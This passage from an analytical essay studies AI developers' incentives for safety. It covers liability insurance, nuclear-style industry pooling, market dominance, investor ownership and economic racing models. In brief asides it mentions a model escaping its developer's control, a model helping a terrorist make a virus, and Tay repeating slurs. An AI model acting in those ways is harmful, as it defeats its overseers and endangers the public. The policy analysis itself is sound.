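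The law professor Zephyr Teachout is more suspicious of such proposals. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she accuses AI companies of using their warnings about catastrophe to seek exemptions from existing law, including through a regulator of their own and an end to state rules. Her criticism is strongest against companies that want new federal rules to replace a victim's right to sue, and weaker against those that would accept both.

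### What insurers will cover

The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy that covers up to $50 million in losses from errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times. That is one thirty-thousandth of Anthropic's value at its offering. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of coverage and could afford it, but nobody sells that much. Anthropic told investors that it might be unable to insure some AI risks at a reasonable price, or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

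The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risks insurers cover fall under ordinary policies that don't mention AI. Insurers are now rewriting these policies. Since January 2026 they have been able to add a standard clause that excludes injury and property damage arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states by the middle of the year. A filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, so the number doesn't show how many businesses have lost coverage.

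Special AI insurance policies fill some of the gaps, but not always the important ones. Some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, so they might not cover an agent that did something nobody intended. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, and even developers can't fully explain their models.

An employee's mistake usually affects one customer, but a model can repeat the same mistake for thousands of businesses before anyone notices. If those businesses are all insured, their claims arrive together. The problem is worse when one developer dominates, because a single fault in its model could affect most of the businesses that use AI. Insurers prefer many small, unrelated risks, so they may charge more or cover less when one model has most of the market.

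Even a small policy can improve safety if the insurer tests the model before selling the policy. The insurer then has a financial reason to find faults, and customers and investors learn that an outsider was willing to risk money on the model. Coverage limits are too small to make a large developer careless, since it would still bear almost all of a serious loss. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested enforcing the industry's voluntary safety accord through executives' personal liability insurance. Insurers could in some cases refuse to cover executives over a safety problem that the company had reported internally. That would get executives' attention, but it might also discourage employees from reporting problems.

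### Charging every nuclear operator for one accident

When the United States began to license commercial nuclear plants, insurers wouldn't sell enough coverage for a major accident. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited liability for an accident to about $560 million. Private insurance supplied the first $60 million, and the government promised the rest. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's part with charges on the operators. Tian notes the $560 million limit in *Selected Essays*, which considers a similar system for advanced AI.

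A nuclear plant operator must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns, plus a small surcharge for legal costs. There are about 95 reactors, so the system can pay out roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing above that amount, though Congress has promised to consider what else to do.

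Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and the remaining $9.5 billion is split among the industry's reactors, at $100 million each. A company with one reactor in Texas pays $100 million for an accident in Pennsylvania, so it has a financial reason to care how other companies run their plants, even though it owns only about 1 percent of the industry's reactors.

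The charge turns harm to outsiders into a loss for the whole industry. A monopolist that owned all 95 reactors would pay the same $9.5 billion that separate owners pay between them. No single owner's share is large enough to justify policing the others alone, but the owners can pay for inspectors together. INPO already provided such inspectors, and the charge gives the owners another reason to support it.

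The system also avoids some of the legal problems that leave victims uncompensated. The pool covers accidents even when a supplier or contractor was to blame, so victims don't have to work out which company to sue. After the most serious accidents, operators must also give up certain legal defenses.

However, an operator that causes an accident pays the same charge per reactor as everyone else. An operator with one reactor and $3 billion in assets could lose all $3 billion if it alone were liable for the $10 billion accident. Under Price-Anderson, it would pay $100 million and probably lose its reactor. The system gives operators more reason to prevent accidents at each other's plants, but less reason to prevent accidents at their own. Nuclear plants have inspectors and a strict regulator to make up for this, but AI developers don't yet have an equivalent.

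An AI version of the nuclear system could make the responsible developer pay first. Suppose a developer has $40 billion and its model causes $100 billion of harm. It would lose the full $40 billion, and the other developers would divide the remaining $60 billion in proportion to their revenue. One with 10 percent of their combined revenue would owe $6 billion. Small developers would then have to worry about accidents at their rivals, whereas the argument for dominance assumed that only a large company would. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposed strict but limited liability for the worst AI accidents, with compulsory insurance, based partly on the nuclear system.

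Collecting the money from AI developers would be harder than collecting it from nuclear operators. Nuclear operators sell electricity that people keep buying after an accident elsewhere, and the law lets them pay in installments of about $25 million per reactor per year. AI developers could lose customers and investors just when the charge came due, and OpenAI already spends far more than it earns. A fund that developers paid into beforehand would avoid this problem, but it would have to cover developers abroad, or a company could escape the charge by moving.

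Nobody knows how well the shared charge works in practice, because no American accident has triggered it. Claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, which insurance covered. A worse accident could easily exceed the limit. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. That is about twelve times what the American system could provide, although it includes cleaning up the plant itself, which Price-Anderson doesn't pay for.

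Above the limit, operators are in the same position as Shavell's utility. A precaution that would reduce the damage from an accident from $190 billion to $50 billion would save the public $140 billion, but it would not reduce the operators' liability, because they would owe the $16 billion maximum either way. They still have a reason to make the accident less likely, but only as much as if it would do $16 billion in damage.

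## Catastrophic harm that falls on outsiders

A developer with no competitors would bear all of the AI industry's losses from an accident. But it would bear only a small part of the harm from a pandemic, a collapse of the power grid or human extinction, because most of that harm would fall on people outside the industry, including people not yet born.

The captured fraction is the developer's gain from safety work, *A* + *sR* + *lH*, divided by society's gain, *A* + *R* + *H*. Suppose a month of testing makes ordinary accidents, such as leaks of private records, less likely and lowers expected losses by $1 million for the developer itself (*A*), $4 million for the industry as a whole (*R*) and $1 million for outsiders (*H*). Suppose also that the developer expects to pay outsiders nothing (*l* = 0). With 10 percent of the market (*s* = 0.1), the developer gains $1.4 million of society's $6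 million, or 23 percent. With the whole market (*s* = 1), it gains $5 million, or 83 percent.

Now suppose the testing makes a catastrophe less likely and lowers outsiders' expected losses by $95 million instead of $1 million, so that society gains $100 million in total. The developer with 10 percent of the market captures 1.4 percent of that gain, and the monopolist captures 5 percent. The monopolist still gains $3.6 million more than the small developer, the same difference as in the first case. The small developer will therefore take a precaution only if its benefit to society is at least 71 times its cost, and the monopolist only if the benefit is at least 20 times the cost.

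Liability can raise the captured fraction more than market share can. If the small developer expected to pay for 5 percent of the harm to outsiders, its captured fraction would rise by 4.75 percentage points, whereas a tenfold increase in its market share would raise it by 3.6 points.

The money would be hard to collect. If the testing removes a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of $95 million means an actual loss of $95 trillion. Five percent of that is $4.75 trillion, about three times what Anthropic was worth at its share offering, so the developer would be judgment-proof. A proposal published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) would make the leading developers jointly liable for whatever one of them couldn't pay, but their combined assets would still limit how much they could pay. A charge collected before any accident would avoid this problem, since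 5 percent of the expected harm is only $4.75 million. But someone would have to estimate the expected harm, and experts disagree enormously about it.

### How much a monopolist has to lose

The result depends on the size of the industry's loss relative to the harm to outsiders. The last column of this table gives the liability share that would strengthen a small developer's incentives as much as the rise in market share does.

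| Case | Captured with 10% of the market | Captured with 100% | Equivalent liability share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident (*A* = 1, *R* = 4, *H* = 1) | 23% | 83% | None (even full liability adds less) |
| Catastrophe (*A* = 1, *R* = 4, *H* = 95) | 1.4% | 5% | 3.8% |
| Catastrophe with ten times the industry loss (*R* = 40) | 3.7% | 30% | 38% |
| Catastrophe with three times the harm to outsiders (*H* = 285) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

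Market share matters a lot in the third case. But the industry can't lose more than it is worth, and the harm to outsiders can far exceed that. Suppose all AI developers together are worth $5 trillion, and governments respond to an accident by shutting them down. If the accident also does $1 trillion of damage to outsiders, a monopolist bears 83 percent of the total loss. If it kills ten million people, with each life valued at $10 million (roughly the figure US agencies use), the monopolist bears just under 5 percent. If it kills every American, the monopolist bears about 0.15 percent.

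Dominance therefore helps most to prevent accidents that would do fairly limited damage but frighten governments into closing the industry. Three Mile Island was close to this, since it did fairly little harm to outsiders but made other nuclear operators fear for their whole business.

A low captured fraction doesn't prove that a monopolist releases models too early, because it also keeps only part of the benefit of releasing them. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, worked out when the two balance. In their model, a monopolist can release a product now or test it for another period. The product may be unsafe, and the monopolist pays for only part of the harm if it is. Its timing is right for society only if:

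harm it doesn't pay for ÷ harm it pays for = customers' gain ÷ its profit

If the monopolist bears 5 percent of the harm, the left side is 19, so customers would have to gain $19 for every dollar of its profit. That may be realistic for a company with a very useful product and thin margins. But a monopolist can usually raise its prices, which increases its share of the benefit of an early release but not its share of the harm. Dominance could therefore make a premature release more likely. The model also assumes that a developer can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product, but after an extinction it would be too late for that.

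### What society should spend, and what it does

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) estimates how much it is worth paying to make extinction less likely. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying, which is more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality rate was about 0.3 percent.

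In Jones's model, people decide how much of their income to give up over the next decade to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. They should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good as it would if they consumed it, which implies:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life, measured in years of consumption, is about 180 for an average American. Jones suggests that effectiveness is at least 0.01 and takes the risk to be 1 percent. Spending should therefore be at least 0.01 × 1 percent × 180, or 1.8 percent of consumption.

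His full calculation gives a much larger number. He assumes that money could remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is only 0.5 percent, the best amount is 8.3 percent of GDP.

Nobody knows the right values for these assumptions, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. If the extinction risk is 0.1 percent, a tenth of Jones's baseline, and the other baseline numbers stay the same, the best amount falls to zero rather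 than to a tenth as much.

These figures count only people alive today. If Jones also counts an equal number of future people, the baseline rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue, without appealing to distant generations, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

A monopolist would spend far less. Suppose it is worth $5 trillion and faces Jones's baseline risk. Eliminating the half of that risk that can be removed would save it 0.5 percent of its value, or $25 billion, so it would pay at most $2.5 billion a year over the decade. Jones considers one percent of US GDP a low estimate of what society should spend, and that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school.

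Actual spending is also far below that. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main philanthropic funders of AI safety, and its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Many of the numbers are guesses and some grants appear twice, but Jones's 1 percent is still more than 170 times the larger total.

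The grants don't include developers' own spending on safety. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Anthropic reported that 6 percent of its research computing went to safety. If it spent the same share of its entire computing and infrastructure bill on safety, the cost would be about $1.1 billion a year. Even if ten developers each spent twice that, the total including grants would be about $24 billion, less than a tenth of $310 billion.

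However, Jones's percentages cover more than research. Most of what Americans "spent" during the pandemic was activity they gave up, so the profit OpenAI lost by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would count too. A long delay to the best models could cost far more than all current safety research. Delay is also a likelier way to reach Jones's figures, because hiring enough competent people to spend $310 billion a year on research would be hard.

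### Safety that markets don't supply

In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) distinguishes between safety that companies can profit from supplying and safety that they can't. He thinks markets work well when customers suffer the harm soon and can see what caused it. In 2016, for example, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. The embarrassment encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to develop ways of preventing such behavior. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or when it falls on other people, as with air pollution.

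This is close to the distinction between *A* and *H*, but timing also matters. A smoker who gets cancer after thirty years is a customer, but by then the company has already made most of its money from him.

Fire is Nielsen's best example of safety that markets undersupply. By 2014, Americans were spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, about as much as Jones's minimum for AI. This spending included safer building materials, compliance with fire codes, and fire detection systems, but hardly any of it made matches safer. A company that sold every match in the country would have lost few sales when an office building burned down, so it would have had little reason to pay for sprinklers.

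Protection against viruses designed with AI may be similar. Nielsen discusses encrypted screening of DNA orders, devices that detect threats in the environment, and buildings that keep out disease. A developer could fund these, but nearly all the benefit would go to people who might never use its models. Nielsen also doubts that developers would take responsibility for harm done with another company's model, even if that model relied on their methods. A larger market share wouldn't change this, because the harm wouldn't come from the dominant developer's product.

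Nielsen (2025) further argued in *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that safety work supplied by the market can increase the danger. Techniques such as RLHF, which make models more obedient, also help fund more powerful ones. Developers spend more on this kind of safety as they grow, so a dominant developer might do a lot of safety work and still neglect what Nielsen thinks matters most. His argument is weaker if the main danger is a model that escapes its developer's control, because work on obedience would then help prevent the catastrophe.

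Nielsen chose his historical cases to illustrate the distinction, and some are less clear than he suggests. He treats aviation as a success for market-supplied safety because deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. But airlines are among the most heavily regulated businesses, and they lose few passengers after a single crash. The general pattern still seems right, and it gives no reason to expect a dominant developer to pay for protections that mostly help outsiders.

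### Founders and staff would die too

An AI developer differs from a polluting factory because its founders, employees and shareholders would die in any extinction it caused, which gives them a very strong personal reason to prevent one. But their stake is still small compared with everyone else's combined.

Suppose a founder owns 2 percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and a month's delay would lower the company's value by 1 percent. The delay costs the company $15 billion and the founder $300 million. Suppose also that the founder consumes $50 million a year and values his own life at 180 times that, or $9 billion. Self-preservation alone then justifies his loss only if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 30. Valuing the lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each justifies the company's whole $15 billion loss if the delay lowers that chance by about 1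 in 230,000.

Counting more people as insiders helps very little. If each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees cares about five relatives as much as about themselves, there are about 32,000 insiders, or one in every 250,000 people in the world. Millions of people may own shares through pension funds, but hardly any of them know what the developer is deciding, and somebody else usually casts their votes.

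A founder's personal stake also depends on how large they believe the danger is. Nielsen points out that people who dismiss the danger have "far more interest in remaining alive" than in money or power. He takes this as a sign that most of them sincerely think the risk is low. If so, their wish to live gives them no reason to slow down.

It might even give them a reason to hurry. In earlier work, Jones found that people could rationally accept fairly large risks of extinction if AI also reduced mortality. An older founder who expects AI to cure cancer and extend his life could lose more from a ten-year delay than a younger person would. Wealthy insiders might also expect to survive a catastrophe short of extinction, such as a pandemic that killed 1 percent of people.

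None of this depends much on market share, since the founder of a small developer would die too. Dominance could still matter, because a founder with many rivals may think that stopping would make no difference. Economic models of racing cover this problem in more detail.

### Investors who own a little of everything

Many investors hold shares in almost every listed company. Finance researchers call them *universal owners*. If an AI accident shuts down factories and airlines, a pension fund of this kind loses money on its shares in the affected companies even if nobody sues the developer. It should therefore want developers to take more care than an investor who owns only AI companies would want them to take.

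Suppose that $20 million of the $95 million in expected harm to outsiders is lost profits at other listed companies. Someone who owned every listed company would bear $25 million of the $100 million total, while a monopolist would bear only $5 million. Diversified ownership could therefore, in theory, strengthen the incentive for safety work much more than market dominance does, even with dozens of developers. But such owners would also gain if AI made other companies more profitable, so they might want faster releases as well as safer ones.

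The evidence that universal owners vote to curb externalities is mixed. *Do Universal Owners Vote to Curb Negative Corporate Externalities?* (2019) examined how 213 American fund families voted on 13,108 shareholder resolutions from 2013 to 2016. Universal owners supported resolutions about externalities less often than otherwise similar funds.

*Les votes des investisseurs institutionnels sur les externalités produites par les entreprises* (Brière, Pouget and Ureche-Rangau, 2020) studies the 2014 votes of BlackRock and Norway's sovereign wealth fund, two of the largest investors. Both investors opposed management more often on externalities than on financial matters. The two results could both be true, since an investor can object to pollution more often than to executive pay and still object to it less often than other investors do.

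Oversight is weak partly because the people who vote the shares often don't own them. *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* distinguishes universal owners from the large asset managers that invest for them. An index fund manager that charges 0.05 percent a year earns only an extra $50 million a year from preserving $100 billion of its clients' wealth. It pays the full cost of persuading a company to be more careful, while competing funds share the benefit. Gilje, Gormley and Levit found that the growth of index funds can weaken company managers' incentive to consider how their decisions affect other firms, because some investors don't notice whether those decisions help the rest of their portfolio.

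Even investors who notice may not have enough votes. At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, the most popular proposal on AI governance received about 27 percent of the vote, according to UAO Research (2026), a publisher that uses AI to help draft its reports. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls about 61 percent of the votes. If he opposed the proposal and the 27 percent is a share of all votes, including his, about 70 percent of the other votes supported it. Investors don't always want to intervene even when they could. At IBM, which no founder controls, a proposal on AI bias received only 2.4 percent.

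These proposals also dealt with AI governance in general rather than catastrophes. Institutional Investor's *AI Diligence Question Every Asset Owner Should Be Asking* says that investors have frameworks for bias and privacy but almost none for the safety of the most advanced models, and that investors in unlisted developers generally have no vote. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), which draws on roundtables with 62 institutional investors, notes that the role of investors has received little attention. Investors may become more active, but there is little sign so far that they make developers take most of the harm to outsiders into account.

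### Leaders who care about strangers

Some people who run AI companies may want to protect outsiders even when it costs them money. In the catastrophe example, a leader who counts a dollar of harm to a stranger as 5 cents of the company's own money adds 4.75 points to the captured fraction. A 5 percent liability share has the same effect, but only if the company can pay the damages. A weight of only 3.8 percent on harm to strangers raises the fraction as much as the tenfold rise in market share does.

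This is the best of the three replies, because even weak concern for others becomes important when so many people could die. But it is a reason to care who runs a developer rather than how large it is. A developer with 10 percent of the market whose leader gives strangers a weight of 5 percent captures more of the benefit than a monopolist whose leader gives them none.

The people most worried about AI may be less likely to run AI companies. Nielsen attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 but declined further involvement, partly because he feared the long-run effects might be terrible. If others with the same fear also stay out, the remaining candidates will tend to be people who think the danger is smaller or think they can handle it better than someone else.

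Dominance can make it easier for a leader to act on concern for strangers, if it brings high profits or a secure lead. It can also make more money available for charity. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has a large stake in OpenAI that becomes more valuable as the company grows. The foundation may give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, according to the bulletin's estimate, and its work includes biosecurity. But a leader who mainly wants higher profits could use the same freedom to skip safety work, since fewer customers could leave.

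### When one model is used everywhere

Dominance could also make a catastrophe larger. Choi and colleagues note that if banks and hospitals rely on a few AI systems, a fault in one system could disrupt many of them at once.

Suppose hospitals use ten AI models, each with a tenth of the market and a 1 percent chance of failing this year. If harm is proportional to the number of hospitals affected, switching every hospital to one model with the same chance of failure leaves expected harm unchanged, because failures become a tenth as common but ten times as large.

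But harm probably grows faster than that. If a tenth of hospitals lose their systems, they can send patients to the others, but they can't if every hospital loses its systems. Suppose harm grows with the square of the fraction affected, so that a failure at a tenth of hospitals does a hundredth of the harm of a failure everywhere. Expected harm is then ten times higher with one model than with ten, and a monopolist would have to make its model ten times less likely to fail to offset this.

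Ten models protect hospitals no better than one if they all have the same faults. Many AI products build on a few foundation models and may inherit their faults, and developers train their models in similar ways. A monopolist can also fix every customer's system with one repair, although a bad update could break them all just as quickly.

The comparison changes if a single bad model is enough to cause the catastrophe. For example, one model that helps a terrorist make a virus could kill millions of people even if hardly anyone else uses it. If ten models each have an independent 1 percent chance of failing this way, the chance that at least one fails is about 9.6 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single model. Concentration reduces this danger only if it leaves fewer capable models.

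## Economic models of one developer and of several

A developer that expected to pay for all the harm from an unsafe model might still release it too early, because a rival that released first could take its customers. If a month of testing sends customers to a rival, the developer loses their business, but society loses little because those customers still get a similar product. With a rival, the developer therefore loses more from delay than society does, even if the developer captures the whole benefit of safety work.

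In most economic models of this problem, a single developer takes fewer risks than two developers do. The models differ on whether ten developers are more dangerous than two, and few include a leader with close followers.

### When one developer releases too early or too late

In the monopoly model by Choi and colleagues, a safe system earns the developer a profit of 1 and customers gain *C*. An unsafe one does harm *D*, of which the developer pays *L*. Suppose the monopolist must release the system now or never. It will release if the chance that the system is unsafe is below a limit that depends on what it would have to pay:

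monopolist's limit = 1 ÷ (1 + L)

Society also counts the customers' gain and the rest of the harm:

society's limit = (1 + C) ÷ (1 + C + D)

The two limits are equal only if L = D ÷ (1 + C).

For example, if customers gain 4 and the harm is 1,000, the right liability is 200. The monopolist then releases the system only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 0.5 percent, as society would want. If the monopolist can lose at most 50, perhaps because it has few assets, it releases the system even if that chance is as high as 2 percent.

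A monopolist that had to pay the full 1,000 would be too cautious. It would refuse any risk above 0.1 percent, and society would lose useful systems with risks between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. Paying for a fifth of the harm is enough in this example because the monopolist also keeps only a fifth of the benefit.

If the monopolist raises its price and keeps 4 of the 5 units of benefit, it should pay for four-fifths of the harm, or 800. If its liability stays at 50, it will accept a risk of up to 7.4 percent, although society's limit is still 0.5 percent.

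The monopolist can also test the system for one period before deciding whether to release it. Suppose the test catches 90 percent of unsafe systems and the two periods are equally valuable. If the monopolist releases an unsafe system without testing it, the harm reveals the problem, and the monopolist withdraws the system after one period.

| Who decides | Release now | Test, and release if it passes | Never release |
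|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist that pays 50 | Risk below 2.2% | 2.2% to 16.7% | Above 16.7% |
| Society, or a monopolist that pays 200 | Risk below 0.55% | 0.55% to 4.8% | Above 4.8% |

At a risk of 10 percent, the monopolist that pays 50 tests its system and releases it if it passes. Society would be better off if the monopolist never released the system, because the test misses one unsafe system in ten.

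If the test caught fewer than half of unsafe systems, neither monopolist would use it. Each would either release at once or give up, because a period of real use shows for certain whether the system is safe. That reasoning fails for an irreversible catastrophe, but it suggests that better tests give a developer more reason to wait.

### Two developers and the advantage of being first

Choi and colleagues then add a second developer. If only one developer releases in the first period and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other enters. They say this might happen in AI because early users supply data that improves the model, a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, and customers don't want to switch once an assistant has learned their habits.

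Suppose each developer faces the correct liability of 200, a perfect test is available, and each system has an independent 0.6 percent chance of being unsafe. Society would want both developers to test first, and so would a monopolist. A developer that releases alone in the first period expects to lose 0.21 in that period, or about a fifth of a period's profit. But it also expects to gain later from having been first:

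gain from being first = chance that both systems are safe × (first developer's later share − ½)

| Share the first developer keeps | Gain from being first | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | Both wait |
| 65% | 0.15 | Both wait or both release |
| 80% | 0.30 | Both release |

With a share of 80 percent, each developer releases regardless of what it expects the other to do. They arrive together and split the market, so both would have done better to wait. Courts would have to make each developer expect to pay about 265 instead of 200 to rule out this race.

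With a share of 65 percent, the result depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If both release, they split the first period's loss, so each loses 0.10, less than it would lose by arriving second. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. A believable promise to wait could prevent it, but would have no effect with a share of 80 percent.

It is unclear how large the advantage of being first is in practice. OpenAI has kept its early lead in consumer use but not in revenue, so being first may help more with consumers than with businesses that pay by use.

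Choi and colleagues also find that a race is more likely when the two systems are similar, because both are then more likely to be safe and to compete later. This effect is tiny if the risk is small. In the 80 percent case, making the systems completely alike raises the gain from being first only from 0.296 to 0.298. The paper's main illustrations assume that a system is more likely to be unsafe than safe, which makes similarity look more important than it would be for most releases.

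Competition can also delay a release when the two systems share any serious flaw, because one developer's release then shows whether the other's system is safe. In one example, the risk is 3 percent, the liability is 50, a test catches three-quarters of unsafe systems, and the first developer keeps 60 percent of the market. A developer that releases alone expects to earn 0.05, while its rival, which waits, expects 0.39. If both wait, each expects 0.16. Each developer therefore waits for the other to release, although they would earn more in total if one went first.

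Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but it is insufficient only in the sense that more entry would raise the developers' combined profits. If an unsafe system would do 1,000 units of harm and give customers 4 units of benefit, society is better off when both developers wait.

In this example, testing separately also raises the risk of releasing a flawed system. A single developer's test would miss a flaw 25 percent of the time. If two developers each test for the same flaw and keep their results private, there is a 44 percent chance that at least one misses it and releases. If they shared their results and both stopped when either found the flaw, they would miss it only 6 percent of the time.

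### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates rivalry from the harm that a developer ignores. In his model, three AI labs decide how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Faster progress increases the chance of a catastrophe, which would destroy the value of every lab. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

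A lab delays by another month only if the delay reduces the risk by at least this much:

smallest reduction worth a month = N × r + (N − 1) × c × p

*N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the fraction of a payoff's value that a lab loses by getting it a month later. The number *c* measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and *p* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In Gan's example, *r* is 0.25 percent, *c* is 7.5 percent and *p* is one half, so three competing labs need a reduction of about 8.3 percent. If the labs decided together, they would need only 0.25 percent, because one of them will win the prize however fast they all go.

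Gan worked out what would happen if each lab counted all the risk its own research adds, and what would happen if speed didn't affect who wins the prize.

| Risk that each lab counts | Speed helps to win the prize | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A third of what it adds | Yes | 75% |
| All of what it adds | Yes | 33% |
| A third of what it adds | No | 12% |
| All of what it adds | No | 6% |

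Making each lab count all the risk it adds greatly lowers the chance of catastrophe, but rivalry alone still leaves that chance at one in three. Even the 6 percent is not ideal for society, because the labs in this model care only about their own losses.

The results partly depend on how Gan chose his numbers. The 75 percent starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he set the value of a month's lead so that the labs would race as fast as they do in that scenario. Rivalry then accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk from racing, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, rivalry accounts for 44 percent.

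Labs in the model also respond to safety work by speeding up. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would raise the share that goes to capabilities from 50 to 75 percent. The risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, but it would fall further if the labs didn't raise their capabilities share.

### Two rivals or ten

Economists and philosophers have studied this kind of race for about a decade. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an influential early model, *Racing to the precipice*, in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model. Each firm has a level of capability, and precautions slow the firm down. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Firms may also dislike seeing a competitor win (termed "enmity"). Each firm can improve its chance of winning by cutting precautions,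 but this encourages the others to do the same.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match people across a wide range of intellectual work. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety spending makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe. In their model, if more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

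They also find a critical number of firms above which each firm expects to lose from AGI but races to build it anyway. A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, and otherwise the winner gets 100. Two equally matched firms each expect to gain 20. Four firms expect to break even, and five expect to lose 4 each. All five would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out still faces the danger from the other four and gives up its chance of the prize, so it expects to lose 20 instead of 4. Dziuda said such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

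*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation the "suicide region" and finds that the region grows with the size of the shared catastrophe. Private liability can discourage such a race because staying out protects a firm from liability but not from the catastrophe. However, the payment might have to be very large. In the example with five firms, assuming each is equally likely to cause the catastrophe, a firm would drop out only if it expected to pay more than 400 for causing one, four times what it would lose in the catastrophe itself. A firm that had just lost 100 probably couldn't pay that.

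In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner. Below a critical number of firms, they also make AGI safer, because firms can afford more safety as well as more speed. Above that number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A dominant developer's high profits could therefore improve safety if it has few rivals, while the same investment spread across many firms could reduce it.

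Polborn (2025) found in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that adding competitors can make a race safer. In the model, each competitor chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The loosest restrictions alone determine whether that happens, so a competitor that is more careful than the others lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All competitors therefore choose equally loose restrictions, and how loose depends on the one most eager to win.

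Suppose there are *N* competitors, each one's chance of winning is proportional to the power of its technology, and the danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen. Let *v* be the value of winning to the keenest competitor, divided by what it would lose in a catastrophe. Polborn's result then becomes:

chance of catastrophe = (N − 1) × v ÷ [N² + (2N − 1) × v]

| Number of competitors | Chance if winning matters a tenth as much as the catastrophe (v = 0.1) | Chance if winning matters ten times as much (v = 10) |
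|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 29% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 31% |

Two competitors are the worst case when *v* is at most 1. With more competitors, a slightly more powerful technology is less likely to beat all the others, but a catastrophe is just as bad for each competitor.

The assumption that *v* is below 1 is reasonable for people who would die in the catastrophe, but less so for a company whose shareholders think only about money. If a company worth $1 trillion could gain $10 trillion by winning, *v* is 10, and having four competitors is slightly worse than having two or ten.

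The risk is much greater if a small lead is enough to win. In one of Polborn's examples, a technology that is 5 percent more powerful than its only rival wins about four times out of five. Two competitors then accept a 42 percent chance of catastrophe, even though each cares ten times as much about avoiding it as about winning. His formula gives 21 percent for ten competitors, which is too low because any one of them could gain by becoming 10 percent more reckless.

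Polborn also co-developed the 2026 model, in which more firms make the race to AGI riskier. The two results differ because the models make different assumptions about what firms give up for safety. In the 2025 model, the only downside of restrictions is that they make the technology weaker. In the 2026 model, each firm has to divide its money between safety and speed, and adding firms splits a fixed total among more of them.

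Gan's model shows two other reasons for disagreement. The first is what each competitor loses in a catastrophe. In Polborn's model, the loss is mostly fixed, like death. Gan's labs lose only their own expected profits, which shrink as more labs share the market, so they have less reason to be careful. The second is whether an additional competitor adds danger. In Polborn's model, a new competitor that is no more reckless than the others adds none, which makes sense if all the systems share the same hidden flaw. But if each lab could have a separate accident, adding labs makes an accident more likely.

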